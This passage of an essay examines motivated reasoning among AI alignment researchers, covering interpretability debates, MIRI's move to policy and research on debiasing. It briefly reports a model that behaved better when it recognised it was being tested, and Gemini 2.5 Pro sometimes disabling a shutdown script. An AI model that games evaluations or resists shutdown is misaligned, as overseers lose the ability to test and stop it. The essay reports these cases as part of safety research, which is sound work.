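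The team had learned this from its SAE work. For much of 2024, it judged SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations with few active latents. The scores improved, but nobody knew what score would be good enough, or what a better one would make possible. The researchers got quick, precise feedback but learned little from it about whether the method was useful. They thought they would have struggled to reach a confident conclusion about SAEs without practical tests.

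Their main example of the new approach came from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. Interpretability researchers found a pattern in its activations associated with being tested and subtracted it, and the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They derived the most effective pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The DeepMind team acknowledged that subtracting the pattern could in principle have caused the misbehaviour, though it doubted this had happened.

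The team was also willing to set aside its specialist tools. When the researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, they read the model's written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused the model. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, the model always complied. The researchers stopped there and did not examine the model's internals, though doing so was their specialty.

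The team wrote in the post that interpretability researchers, including themselves, have a strong bias towards techniques that are exciting and intellectually satisfying. They also expected curiosity-driven basic science to attract more people than its value justifies, because many researchers find it the most appealing. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, Holly Elmore accused technical researchers of much the same bias, but the team were describing their own field.

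Their new position favours them in other ways. They urge other interpretability researchers to join them, and they call task-based work the most neglected and tractable part of interpretability. So their view of what the field needs still matches what they do, even though both have changed. They expected readers to suspect them of trying to prove themselves useful to Google, and answered that they have a lot of autonomy and that several researchers outside AI companies had argued for the same approach. Readers outside Google can check only the second of these claims.

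### The case for carrying on

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argued that researchers should keep aiming for a full understanding of neural networks. First, people often cannot tell from a model's behaviour which of several explanations is right, especially if the model may be scheming. Second, future systems will probably differ greatly from today's, and a safety method is more likely to keep working, or to give warning before it fails, if people know why it works.

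He also denied that ambitious work lacks feedback. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit, a set of parts that together produce the behaviour. The circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, which move information between words, and each head had 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500. Gao's team had since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, using a slightly stricter test of whether the rest of the model could be ignored.

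Gao pointed out that the comparison is imperfect because his team trained new models designed to be easier to understand. He guessed that the method could be extended to existing models. He also wrote that every current technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of understanding researchers can devise, so they have to measure progress with weaker ones. An advocate who only wanted to make his field look successful would have had little reason to mention this.

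Gao has the same kind of stake as the people he was answering, since he was defending a programme he had contributed a main result to. But much of the disagreement is about what counts as progress. The DeepMind team wants to judge ambitious work by its results on practical tasks, where it has done poorly. Gao judges it by how simple and faithful its explanations are, and it has improved a lot by that measure. Each side's preferred measure makes its own work look better, and a wish for a particular answer could influence the choice of measure without anyone misreading a result.

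*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later critique of the DeepMind team's position, warns that if the field adopts the practical measure, interpretability research could survive only where it outperforms other methods, whether or not it produces any understanding. Interpretability carries burdens that those methods don't, yet it would have to compete with them on the tasks that suit them.

A commenter on Gao's post raised the opposite worry, that full understanding is unattainable because an AI system contains more detail than any person can hold in their head. The commenter could not see how aiming only for explanations good enough to use would differ from the pragmatic approach, but liked most of the ambitious projects and thought the two sides might hardly disagree about what to do. The DeepMind team likewise wanted reverse-engineering to continue as "one bet among several". As in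 Kitcher's model of divided labour, the field may do better with people working on both approaches, whatever leads each group to prefer its own.

Work since then has given neither side a decisive advantage. The title of *AlgZoo*, a post from January 2026, describes its subject as "uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters", whereas commercial models have billions. The fact that such small models remain uninterpreted suggests that full understanding is still far off, although Gao would start with small unsolved cases anyway. Pragmatic methods have problems too. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises tools that describe a model's activations in ordinary language, because users cannot trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the tool may invent thoughts the model never had.

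### The institute that stopped putting theory first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had worked on agent foundations since 2013. In 2020 it announced that a newer line of research, begun in 2017, had largely failed. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI said that policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on.

MIRI's new objective, according to its communications strategy, was to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gave two reasons for the change. MIRI's leaders had become increasingly pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt this development for a very long time.

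The change lasted. In late 2024, a member of MIRI's communications team said it still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". By June 2026, MIRI was publishing commentary, daily digests and a podcast about AI news for a general audience. It hoped that readers who came for subjects such as jobs and privacy would also engage with its warnings about the long term.

MIRI was known for its research and gave up a good deal by moving away from it, which is strong evidence that its leaders had lost confidence in solving the problem through research. But they had become pessimistic about everyone's technical work, including their rivals', and did not say that interpretability or evaluations had turned out to matter more than theory. Someone could share that pessimism and still rank theory above every other technical specialty, so MIRI's reversal could leave the own-specialty gap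 unchanged. It also left the institute's best-known belief, that alignment is extremely hard, stronger than before.

The theorists themselves mostly did not change their minds. MIRI announced that its Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June 2024 to continue its work independently. Abram Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, described this as MIRI eliminating the team. He had spent much of his research time that year on discussions about the decision, and later on grant and job applications. By August he had no funding, and he was mostly setting that worry aside to return to the problems he considered most important.

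Demski's account is relevant to financially motivated reasoning. If a researcher valued theory only because of a salary, that opinion should weaken when the salary stops. His apparently did not, although he had been out of a job for only a little over a month and was still hoping for grants to do the same kind of work. Either conviction or an attachment unrelated to money would explain his decision.

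Reversal also took much longer at MIRI than at Google DeepMind. About eleven years passed between MIRI's turn to agent foundations and its turn to policy, while SAEs went from a main goal to a lower priority at DeepMind in eleven months. The DeepMind team could test SAEs against a rival method on a few thousand prompts, but nobody had a comparable test of whether a theory of idealised agents would make future systems safe. A stronger attachment at MIRI would also have slowed its reversal, and the two explanations can't be told apart from the dates alone. MIRI's decision was also larger, because it dropped its main activity while the DeepMind team dropped one method.

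### Individual moves

Individual researchers have also described moving away from work they trained in. In the discussion of the SAE report, one person who had worked on the early experiments said they had "more broadly updated down on interp", the broader conclusion that Marks had recommended. They had since moved partly into a different specialty, doing little mechanistic interpretability and working on evaluations and practical uses of models' internals.

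Daniel Tan announced a smaller change of approach in a December 2024 post called *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*. As the title suggests, he changed methods but stayed within interpretability.

No prominent evaluator appears to have concluded in public that the field should do something other than evaluations. Apollo Research criticised evaluations severely, as did Summerfield and colleagues, but both wanted better evaluations. Evaluators may have had less reason to turn against their approach, since companies and governments have come to rely on their tests. The specialty is also younger than alignment theory, so there has been less time for anyone to become disillusioned with it.

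### How much weight the reversals can bear

The table compares what each group gave up with what it kept.

| Who | Gave up | Moved to | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's team | SAEs as a priority, then complete reverse-engineering | Practical tasks using any method that works | Its skills with models' internals |
| MIRI's leaders | Technical research as the priority | Policy and public communication | The belief that alignment is extremely hard |
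| MIRI's theorists | Their jobs | Independent research | Their specialty |
| The contributor to the SAE experiments | Most mechanistic interpretability | Evaluations and uses of models' internals | Some of the same skills |

Researchers seem to find it easier to give up a method than a skill. People who want to believe that their training was worthwhile would accept that SAEs disappointed but conclude that knowing how to work with activations is still valuable. But personal fit predicts the same moves, since someone with years of practice at examining models' internals should usually take up nearby work even if they judge every specialty's importance perfectly. Google DeepMind gave this reason openly, listing the skills it thought gave interpretability researchers a comparative advantage. MIRI is the main exception, since it moved to policy work, which needs quite different skills, as one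 reader of its announcement remarked.

Statements against an author's interest deserve extra weight, but researchers' interests change when they switch approaches. Evidence against SAEs was unwelcome to the DeepMind team until it decided to leave them, after which the same evidence justified the decision. The experiment is therefore the most persuasive part of the team's case, because the team chose a task on which it expected SAEs to win, and the SAEs lost. The team's later recommendation that others follow it into pragmatic work is ordinary advocacy, and readers should treat it like Gao's.

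It is hard to judge motivated reasoning from the number of reversals without knowing how many researchers saw the same evidence and carried on. According to Wiblin, mechanistic interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Suppose 300 people worked in the field and 6 publicly changed their minds. If the evidence should have persuaded 12 of the 300, half of those 12 responded as they should have, but if it should have persuaded 150, only 4% did. Nobody knows which estimate is closer, because people who stay rarely publish their reasons. Some who leave don't explain themselves either, so public reversals undercount the people who changed their minds.

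Researchers may gain from announcing a reversal. LessWrong's curators promoted the SAE report partly because it communicated "a deeper shift" in response to negative results, and they also promoted Nanda's May 2025 post. Another reader of MIRI's announcement praised its "impressive epistemic humility". Nanda gave a talk on his team's new strategy, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the day after publishing it. In a community that admires people for changing their minds, researchers who want status can also be motivated to reverse their position.

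The rewards were mixed, however. One commenter on the DeepMind team's post complained that almost everyone in the field seemed to have given up on understanding intelligence, and argued that the most important discoveries come from curiosity rather than plans to have an impact. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. MIRI received praise for its humility after its leaders changed their minds, but Demski's colleagues had to find new funding as a result.

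## How to tell a rationalization from a real comparative advantage

When Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction, it stayed close to its old skills and said that its members had a comparative advantage there. A researcher who just did not want to start again could give the same reason. To judge such a claim, an observer needs some idea of how much researchers lose by moving to a new specialty.

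### What it costs to change topic

*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 25 million scientific papers, along with patents. It measured how far a paper had moved from its authors' earlier work by comparing the journals it cited with those they had cited before. The larger the move, the less likely the paper was to become one of the most cited in its field. The drop was steep, appeared in nearly every field, and had grown over five decades.

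Researchers choose whether to change topics, and this can distort the comparison in either direction. Those whose old topic was going badly may be more likely to leave, and might have written weak papers on any topic. Others move only when they have an unusually good idea, which would hide part of the drop in impact that comes from moving. Hill and colleagues therefore also looked at events that researchers had not chosen. Scientists who had built on someone else's work that was later retracted tended to move away from it, and their new papers had less impact. COVID-19 drew in researchers from many fields, and papers on the pandemic did worse when they were by researchers who had moved furthest from their earlier work.

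Citations don't show how much of this loss comes from a lack of skill. Researchers in a field may overlook a newcomer's good work because they don't know the newcomer. Citations are also a poor measure of a topic's importance. An outsider's mediocre paper on COVID-19 in 2020 may have done more good than the same person's excellent paper on their usual subject.

Some of the disadvantages of changing fields appear before a research career begins. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) examined 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at a large US university. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's previous degree was in a different subject. After allowing for grades and other differences, an average-sized change of subject lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15%. Among students who enrolled, those who had changed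 subject were about 11% less likely to graduate at any given time, although the data fit anything from 1% to 19%. They published about as much as other students and were cited about as often.

The early disadvantage of changing subject can't come mainly from giving up a reputation, because applicants don't have one yet. But Xiang and colleagues could follow only students the university admitted, and admissions committees may have accepted only the most promising of those changing subject. The similar publication records therefore don't show that applicants in general could change subject without publishing less.

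Kyle Myers measured scientists' reluctance to change research direction by examining which of them applied when the NIH set money aside for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) found that even a small change of direction takes a substantial amount of expected funding. The topic's similarity to a scientist's earlier work mattered far more than the money on offer. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

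In two earlier accounts of the project, Myers estimated how much funding it would take for scientists to change their research. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimated that a scientist would change their research by 30% only if they expected about $4 million in grants, while each competition he studied offered $2 million to $3 million in total. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reprinted the abstract of his working paper, which estimated that a change of one standard deviation would take an extra $1 million a year. The two figures are for changes of different sizes, and both refer to research budgets, not personal pay.

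Scientists might turn down such an offer because they would be less productive on the new topic, or because they enjoy or overrate their current one. Myers's estimates combine these reasons, so we can't use them to measure how much skill a scientist would lose by switching. He also compared winners with applicants whose proposals were equally good but went unfunded because of unrelated budget limits. The winners' research moved towards the funded topic, but the effect faded after four to five years. Targeted grants may still be worth more than their extra cost, because Myers found that they attracted more productive scientists.

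Neither Myers nor Hill studied moves within alignment. An interpretability researcher who takes up evaluations can keep using the same models and much of the same software, so that move may set them back less than most of the moves Myers and Hill measured. A move to theory would probably set them back more.

### Whether AI makes moving cheaper

If AI systems can write and debug research code, someone who doesn't know a field's tools has less to learn before joining it. Nobody appears to have measured whether this has made changing specialty easier. The nearest evidence is James Evans and colleagues' study of 41 million papers, described in FQxI's *Risky Business*, a 2026 article about excessive caution in science. Researchers who used AI published more than three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the tools favoured established fields over new ones. These researchers chose to use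 AI, and most of the papers date from before AI systems could do research engineering, so the study is weak evidence of what a researcher could do with today's systems.

The effect should depend on which specialty a researcher moves to. In the invented figures below, one researcher could produce an equally valuable result in any of the three areas, and AI then cuts the time spent on code by 90%.

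| Specialty | Days on code | Days on everything else | Total before AI | Total with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 15 | 5 | 20 | 6.5 |
| Evaluations | 40 | 10 | 50 | 14 |
| Theory | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Before AI, this researcher is 2.5 times as fast in interpretability as in either alternative. With AI, the advantage over evaluations shrinks slightly, to 2.2, but the advantage over theory grows to 7.7. When AI automates the code, the researcher loses less speed by moving to another area that involves a lot of engineering, and more by moving to one that involves none. If AI also sped up theory tenfold, a theoretical result would take 5 days, less time than an interpretability result. A comparative advantage that someone worked out two years ago may therefore no longer exist.

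### When an inflated opinion changes the decision

Suppose a researcher is 2.5 times as productive in interpretability as in theory. They should switch to theory only if it is more than 2.5 times as important. If they overrate interpretability's importance by a factor of 1.5, they won't switch until theory is 2.5 × 1.5, or 3.75, times as important. The bias leads them to the wrong choice only when theory is actually between 2.5 and 3.75 times as important.

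| Theory's true importance relative to interpretability | Right choice for A | What A does | Share of A's possible value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | Stay | Stays | None |
| 3.0 | Switch | Stays | 17% |
| 3.7 | Switch | Stays | 32% |
| 5.0 | Switch | Switches | None |

Many small biases can together produce a factor of 1.5. Ten choices that each favour one side by 4% multiply to 1.48. A consultant who had worked for a medical device start-up reread his analysis of the device's cost-effectiveness about a decade later and found that he had shaded almost every choice slightly in its favour, though he had believed at the time that he was being objective.

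Newcomers have less protection from A's bias than A does. A newcomer who would be equally good at theory and interpretability should choose theory if it is even slightly more important. If theory is 1.3 times as important and the newcomer adopts A's inflated view of interpretability, they will choose interpretability and produce 23% less value than they could have. If theory is 1.7 times as important, A still ranks it first, so the newcomer chooses correctly. But a funder who divides money in proportion to importance would still give theory too little, 53% on A's figures instead of 63%.

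A could also be wrong about the 2.5 advantage. Believing "I'm much better at this" is as convenient as believing "this matters most", and more respectable. If A's real advantage is only 2, A should switch once theory is twice as important, but will wait until it is 3.75 times as important.

The advantage also shrinks with practice in the other specialty. In the original example, A produces 30 units of value a year in interpretability and 20 in theory. If two years of study double A's productivity in theory, switching produces 20 a year for two years and 40 a year after that. Switching then produces more in total if A has more than four years of useful work left, even though theory is far less than 2.5 times as important. The decision therefore depends partly on how soon A expects AI to transform research, and a researcher who would rather stay has a motive to expect it soon.

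A trial project is a better guide to personal fit than introspection. A researcher could spend two months on a problem in another specialty and ask people who work in it to assess the result. The trial will understate how good the researcher would eventually become, so how fast they improve matters as well as the quality of the result.

### Tests of the claim that one's own field matters most

Little's result implies that no one can infer a motive from a single opinion. But a researcher can ask questions whose answers tend to differ depending on whether a comparative advantage is real or a rationalization.

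One test is to ask what researchers would advise a newcomer to do, because their own fit for the field doesn't bear on that advice. A researcher who says "I wouldn't start in this field now, but I should stay in it" is relying on comparative advantage and doesn't need to overrate the field. One who says newcomers should join is claiming that the field is important, and their own skill can't support that claim. The test can mislead, since a researcher may discourage newcomers from an important area that was short of people ten years ago but now has enough. Senior researchers also benefit from recruits, so the same motive may shape both their belief about the field and their advice.

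Asking whether the researcher held the view before training separates selection from later influences. Memory is poor evidence of earlier views. Goethals and Reckman (1973), in *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes*, changed high-school students' opinions about school busing through a group discussion. When the students tried to recall their earlier opinions, their answers had moved towards their new ones. An old application or email is better evidence, although applicants write what they think a committee wants to read. A change of view may only mean that the researcher learned something, and a view held from the start could still have been shaped by a wish to do enjoyable work.

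Another warning sign is that all of a researcher's separate reasons support the same conclusion, which people in effective altruism call "suspicious convergence". Their stock example is an opera lover who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to support the arts, and then argues to someone who cares only about human welfare that it is the best way to improve that too. The option that is best by one standard is usually good by related standards but seldom the best, because other factors also affect how options rank by those standards.

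Suppose a researcher says that one of five specialties is the most important, the most tractable and the most neglected. If the three rankings were unrelated, the specialty at the top of one would have a 1 in 25 chance of topping the other two. Even if it had an independent 50% chance of topping each of them, its chance of topping both would be only 1 in 4. But it is less surprising for one specialty to top all three rankings when there are few options, as in alignment, or when one fact supports several of the reasons. People also leave out drawbacks when asked to defend a choice, so the considerations they list may not be the ones they used to make it.

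A conclusion that stays the same after a major change of mind deserves similar suspicion. If a researcher used to expect very powerful AI in 2050 and now expects it in 2030, their view of which work is urgent should probably change. If they still rank the same specialty first but give new arguments for it, the arguments may not be the reason they favor it.

A researcher can also write down in advance which result would make them leave their specialty. Suppose they are 50% confident that their approach is sound, and they set a test that a sound approach would pass 80% of the time and an unsound one 30%. Failing would lower their confidence to 22%. If a sound approach would instead pass 95% of the time and an unsound one 90%, passing would raise their confidence only to 51%, and the approach would have less than a one in twelve chance of failing. Researchers who don't want to leave may choose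 the second kind of test without realizing it.

Researchers should also record how far they trust the test, so that they can't quietly decide afterwards that it was badly designed. This record can reveal only bias that arises after it is written, because a motivated researcher may write down an inflated starting confidence. Following the rule rigidly is also risky. In Zollman's ulcer example, researchers abandoned a correct idea after one discouraging study.

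Ranking the other areas with one's own left out shows which standards a researcher uses when they have less at stake. If an interpretability researcher puts evaluations above theory because evaluators get quick feedback, they should be willing to judge interpretability by its feedback too. A group can do the same with its ratings:

| Rated by | Theory | Interpretability | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
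| Theorist | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Interpretability researcher | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Evaluator | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Average without the specialist's own rating | 3.5 | 6.5 | 6 |

All three specialists rank their own area first, but the interpretability and evaluations researchers both rank theory last. Their agreement doesn't settle the matter, because it excludes the theorist, who knows the most about theory. Researchers may also prefer neighbouring areas where their skills would be useful, which would favour interpretability and evaluations over theory.

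Finally, a researcher can try to state the rival case well enough that its supporters accept the account as accurate. The economist Bryan Caplan called this an ideological Turing test. It detects ignorance of the other side and a habit of seeing every problem in terms of one specialty. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* gives a reason to expect many people to fail. For each argument they disliked, Taber and Lodge's most committed and knowledgeable participants listed, on average, more than six thoughts against it and about half a thought in its support. But passing the test doesn't show that someone has given the rival case its proper weight. Schwardmann's debaters could list more opposing arguments after a debate than before it, yet they still favoured the side they had been randomly assigned.

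### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Telling people to be objective does little. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. With no special instructions, each side thought the study it agreed with was better, and the two sides' views moved further apart. The same happened when the experimenters asked people to be as objective and unbiased as possible. The bias disappeared in a third group, who had to ask at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

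In their other experiment, which had no political content, people chose questions to find out whether a stranger had a particular personality, and they tended to choose questions that would confirm it. Drawing their attention to the opposite personality made their choices more balanced, but telling them to be fair did not.

An interpretability researcher could apply the same method to the Google DeepMind team's report by asking, "Would I have called the task unrepresentative if SAEs had beaten linear probes on those prompts?" This kind of question works better for a specific piece of evidence than for a broad claim like "interpretability matters most", because nobody can say exactly what the opposite result would have been for the broad claim.

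Trying too hard to think of alternatives can backfire. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker asked people to list ways an event could have turned out differently. Those who had to list ten found it difficult, and ended up more convinced that the real outcome had been predictable. They seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that there were few good alternatives. A researcher may do better to look for two serious objections than for ten.

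Training can have a lasting effect. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested a computer game that gave players feedback on their own biases and a video that explained the same material. The game reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later. The video reduced it by about 19% both times. The tests resembled the training, though, so people may only have learned to recognise a type of question.

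Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) reduced that problem with training in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. They trained 290 graduate students, some before and some after an unannounced business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Students who had already been trained were less likely to choose the inferior option that confirmed the case's initial hypothesis. However, the teaching timetable determined who trained first, so the order wasn't randomized. The students' answers also didn't affect their careers or reputations, and no trial appears to have tested whether training changes an expert's opinion of their own field. It might not, since Cusimano and Lombrozo found that people sometimes notice a bias and think it justified.

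Having to explain oneself to others helps only under some conditions. In their research review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people considered more sides of a question if they learned, before making up their minds, that they would have to justify their reasoning to an audience whose views they didn't know. People who knew the audience's views tended to adopt them, and people who had already committed to a position put their effort into defending it. A researcher who writes a grant proposal for a funder with well-known preferences has already committed to a position and also knows the audience's views, so neither condition is met.

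Critics within effective altruism point out that organisations in the movement often estimate their own impact and seldom conclude that it is negative, and that these estimates tend to fall when outsiders redo them. Motivated reasoning would produce this pattern, but so could chance, because the estimates that attract attention are often the ones that happened to be too high. There are exceptions. One training organisation decided that its early curriculum had achieved little and dropped large parts of it. An employee of a major funder reported that whenever she examined the case for an AI project, the project looked nearly as likely to do harm as good.

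The critics want the community to pay for independent, critical assessments of its main organisations. They also want organisations to reward dissent among staff, teach newcomers to be sceptical, recruit people with different backgrounds, and hold important debates in public. More committed members could take jobs outside the movement, where their income wouldn't depend on its beliefs.

These proposals are similar to what the experiments support, since an outside assessor has less reason to want a particular answer. But colleagues who review each other's work often share assumptions about whether their organisation's overall strategy makes sense, and outside assessors may depend on the same funder as the organisation they assess. Groups that publish their calculations also attract the most criticism. One critic agreed that an organisation he had singled out was unusually transparent, not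 unusually bad. A year later, he concluded that his critique had provoked a lot of heated discussion but that he knew of no important decision it had changed. A reader replied that it could have improved many small decisions without his hearing about them.

### One researcher, two verdicts

Ines, a hypothetical researcher, has worked on interpretability for eight years. She plans to stay, and she tells audiences that interpretability is what alignment needs most.

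To check her plan, she looks at dated records of two evaluations projects she worked on. The projects took her about twice as long as interpretability projects of similar quality, and she guesses that after a year of practice they would take 1.4 times as long. She then asks six researchers from other specialties how important evaluations are relative to interpretability. Five give figures between 0.8 and 1.3, and the sixth says 1.6.

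On the first five figures, she should stay even if she would improve as much as she expects. On the sixth, moving would lower her output in the first year and raise it in every later year, and the gains would outweigh the loss in the third year. So her choice is reasonable, though not certain. It doesn't depend on her opinion of interpretability, because none of the six people who gave these figures works on it.

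Her public claim needs separate support, and her answers to the tests give it little.

| Test | Ines's answer | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Would she send a newcomer into the field? | Yes, and she is recruiting two students | She believes in the work |
| Did she think so before she trained? | Her doctoral application called theory the most important area | She has learned a lot since then |
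| Do all her reasons agree? | She calls interpretability the most important, tractable and neglected area, and the best for a career | Audiences ask her for the case in favour |
| What would make her leave? | Proof that nobody can ever understand a neural network | Nobody had asked her before |
| How does she rank the other areas? | Evaluations above theory, because evaluators already influence decisions about releasing models | She may value interpretability for different reasons |
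| Can she state the rival case? | Two evaluators accept her summary, but a theorist doesn't | The theorist may be hard to please |

Her claim that interpretability is neglected is the easiest to check, and it is wrong, since interpretability has grown to hundreds of researchers and many in the field consider it popular. No experiment could meet her condition for leaving. Evaluations might also rank above interpretability by the standard she uses to rank them above theory. She would need to fix these faults in her case even if motivated reasoning had played no part in them.

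The other answers are better evidence of how she came to hold the belief. Her opinion of interpretability rose after she entered the field, which rules out the simplest form of selection but fits learning, habits of framing and a directional motive equally well. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that she is rationalizing, but she also hasn't shown that interpretability is what alignment needs most.

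Ines could defend the smaller claim that interpretability is one of several areas worth funding, and the one where she can contribute most. If a funder asks for her help, she can assess interpretability proposals and let a panel that includes researchers from other specialties decide how to divide money between fields. She should replace her condition for leaving with one that could come true within a year or two, such as her best method failing to beat a simple probe on a task she chose because she expected the method to win.
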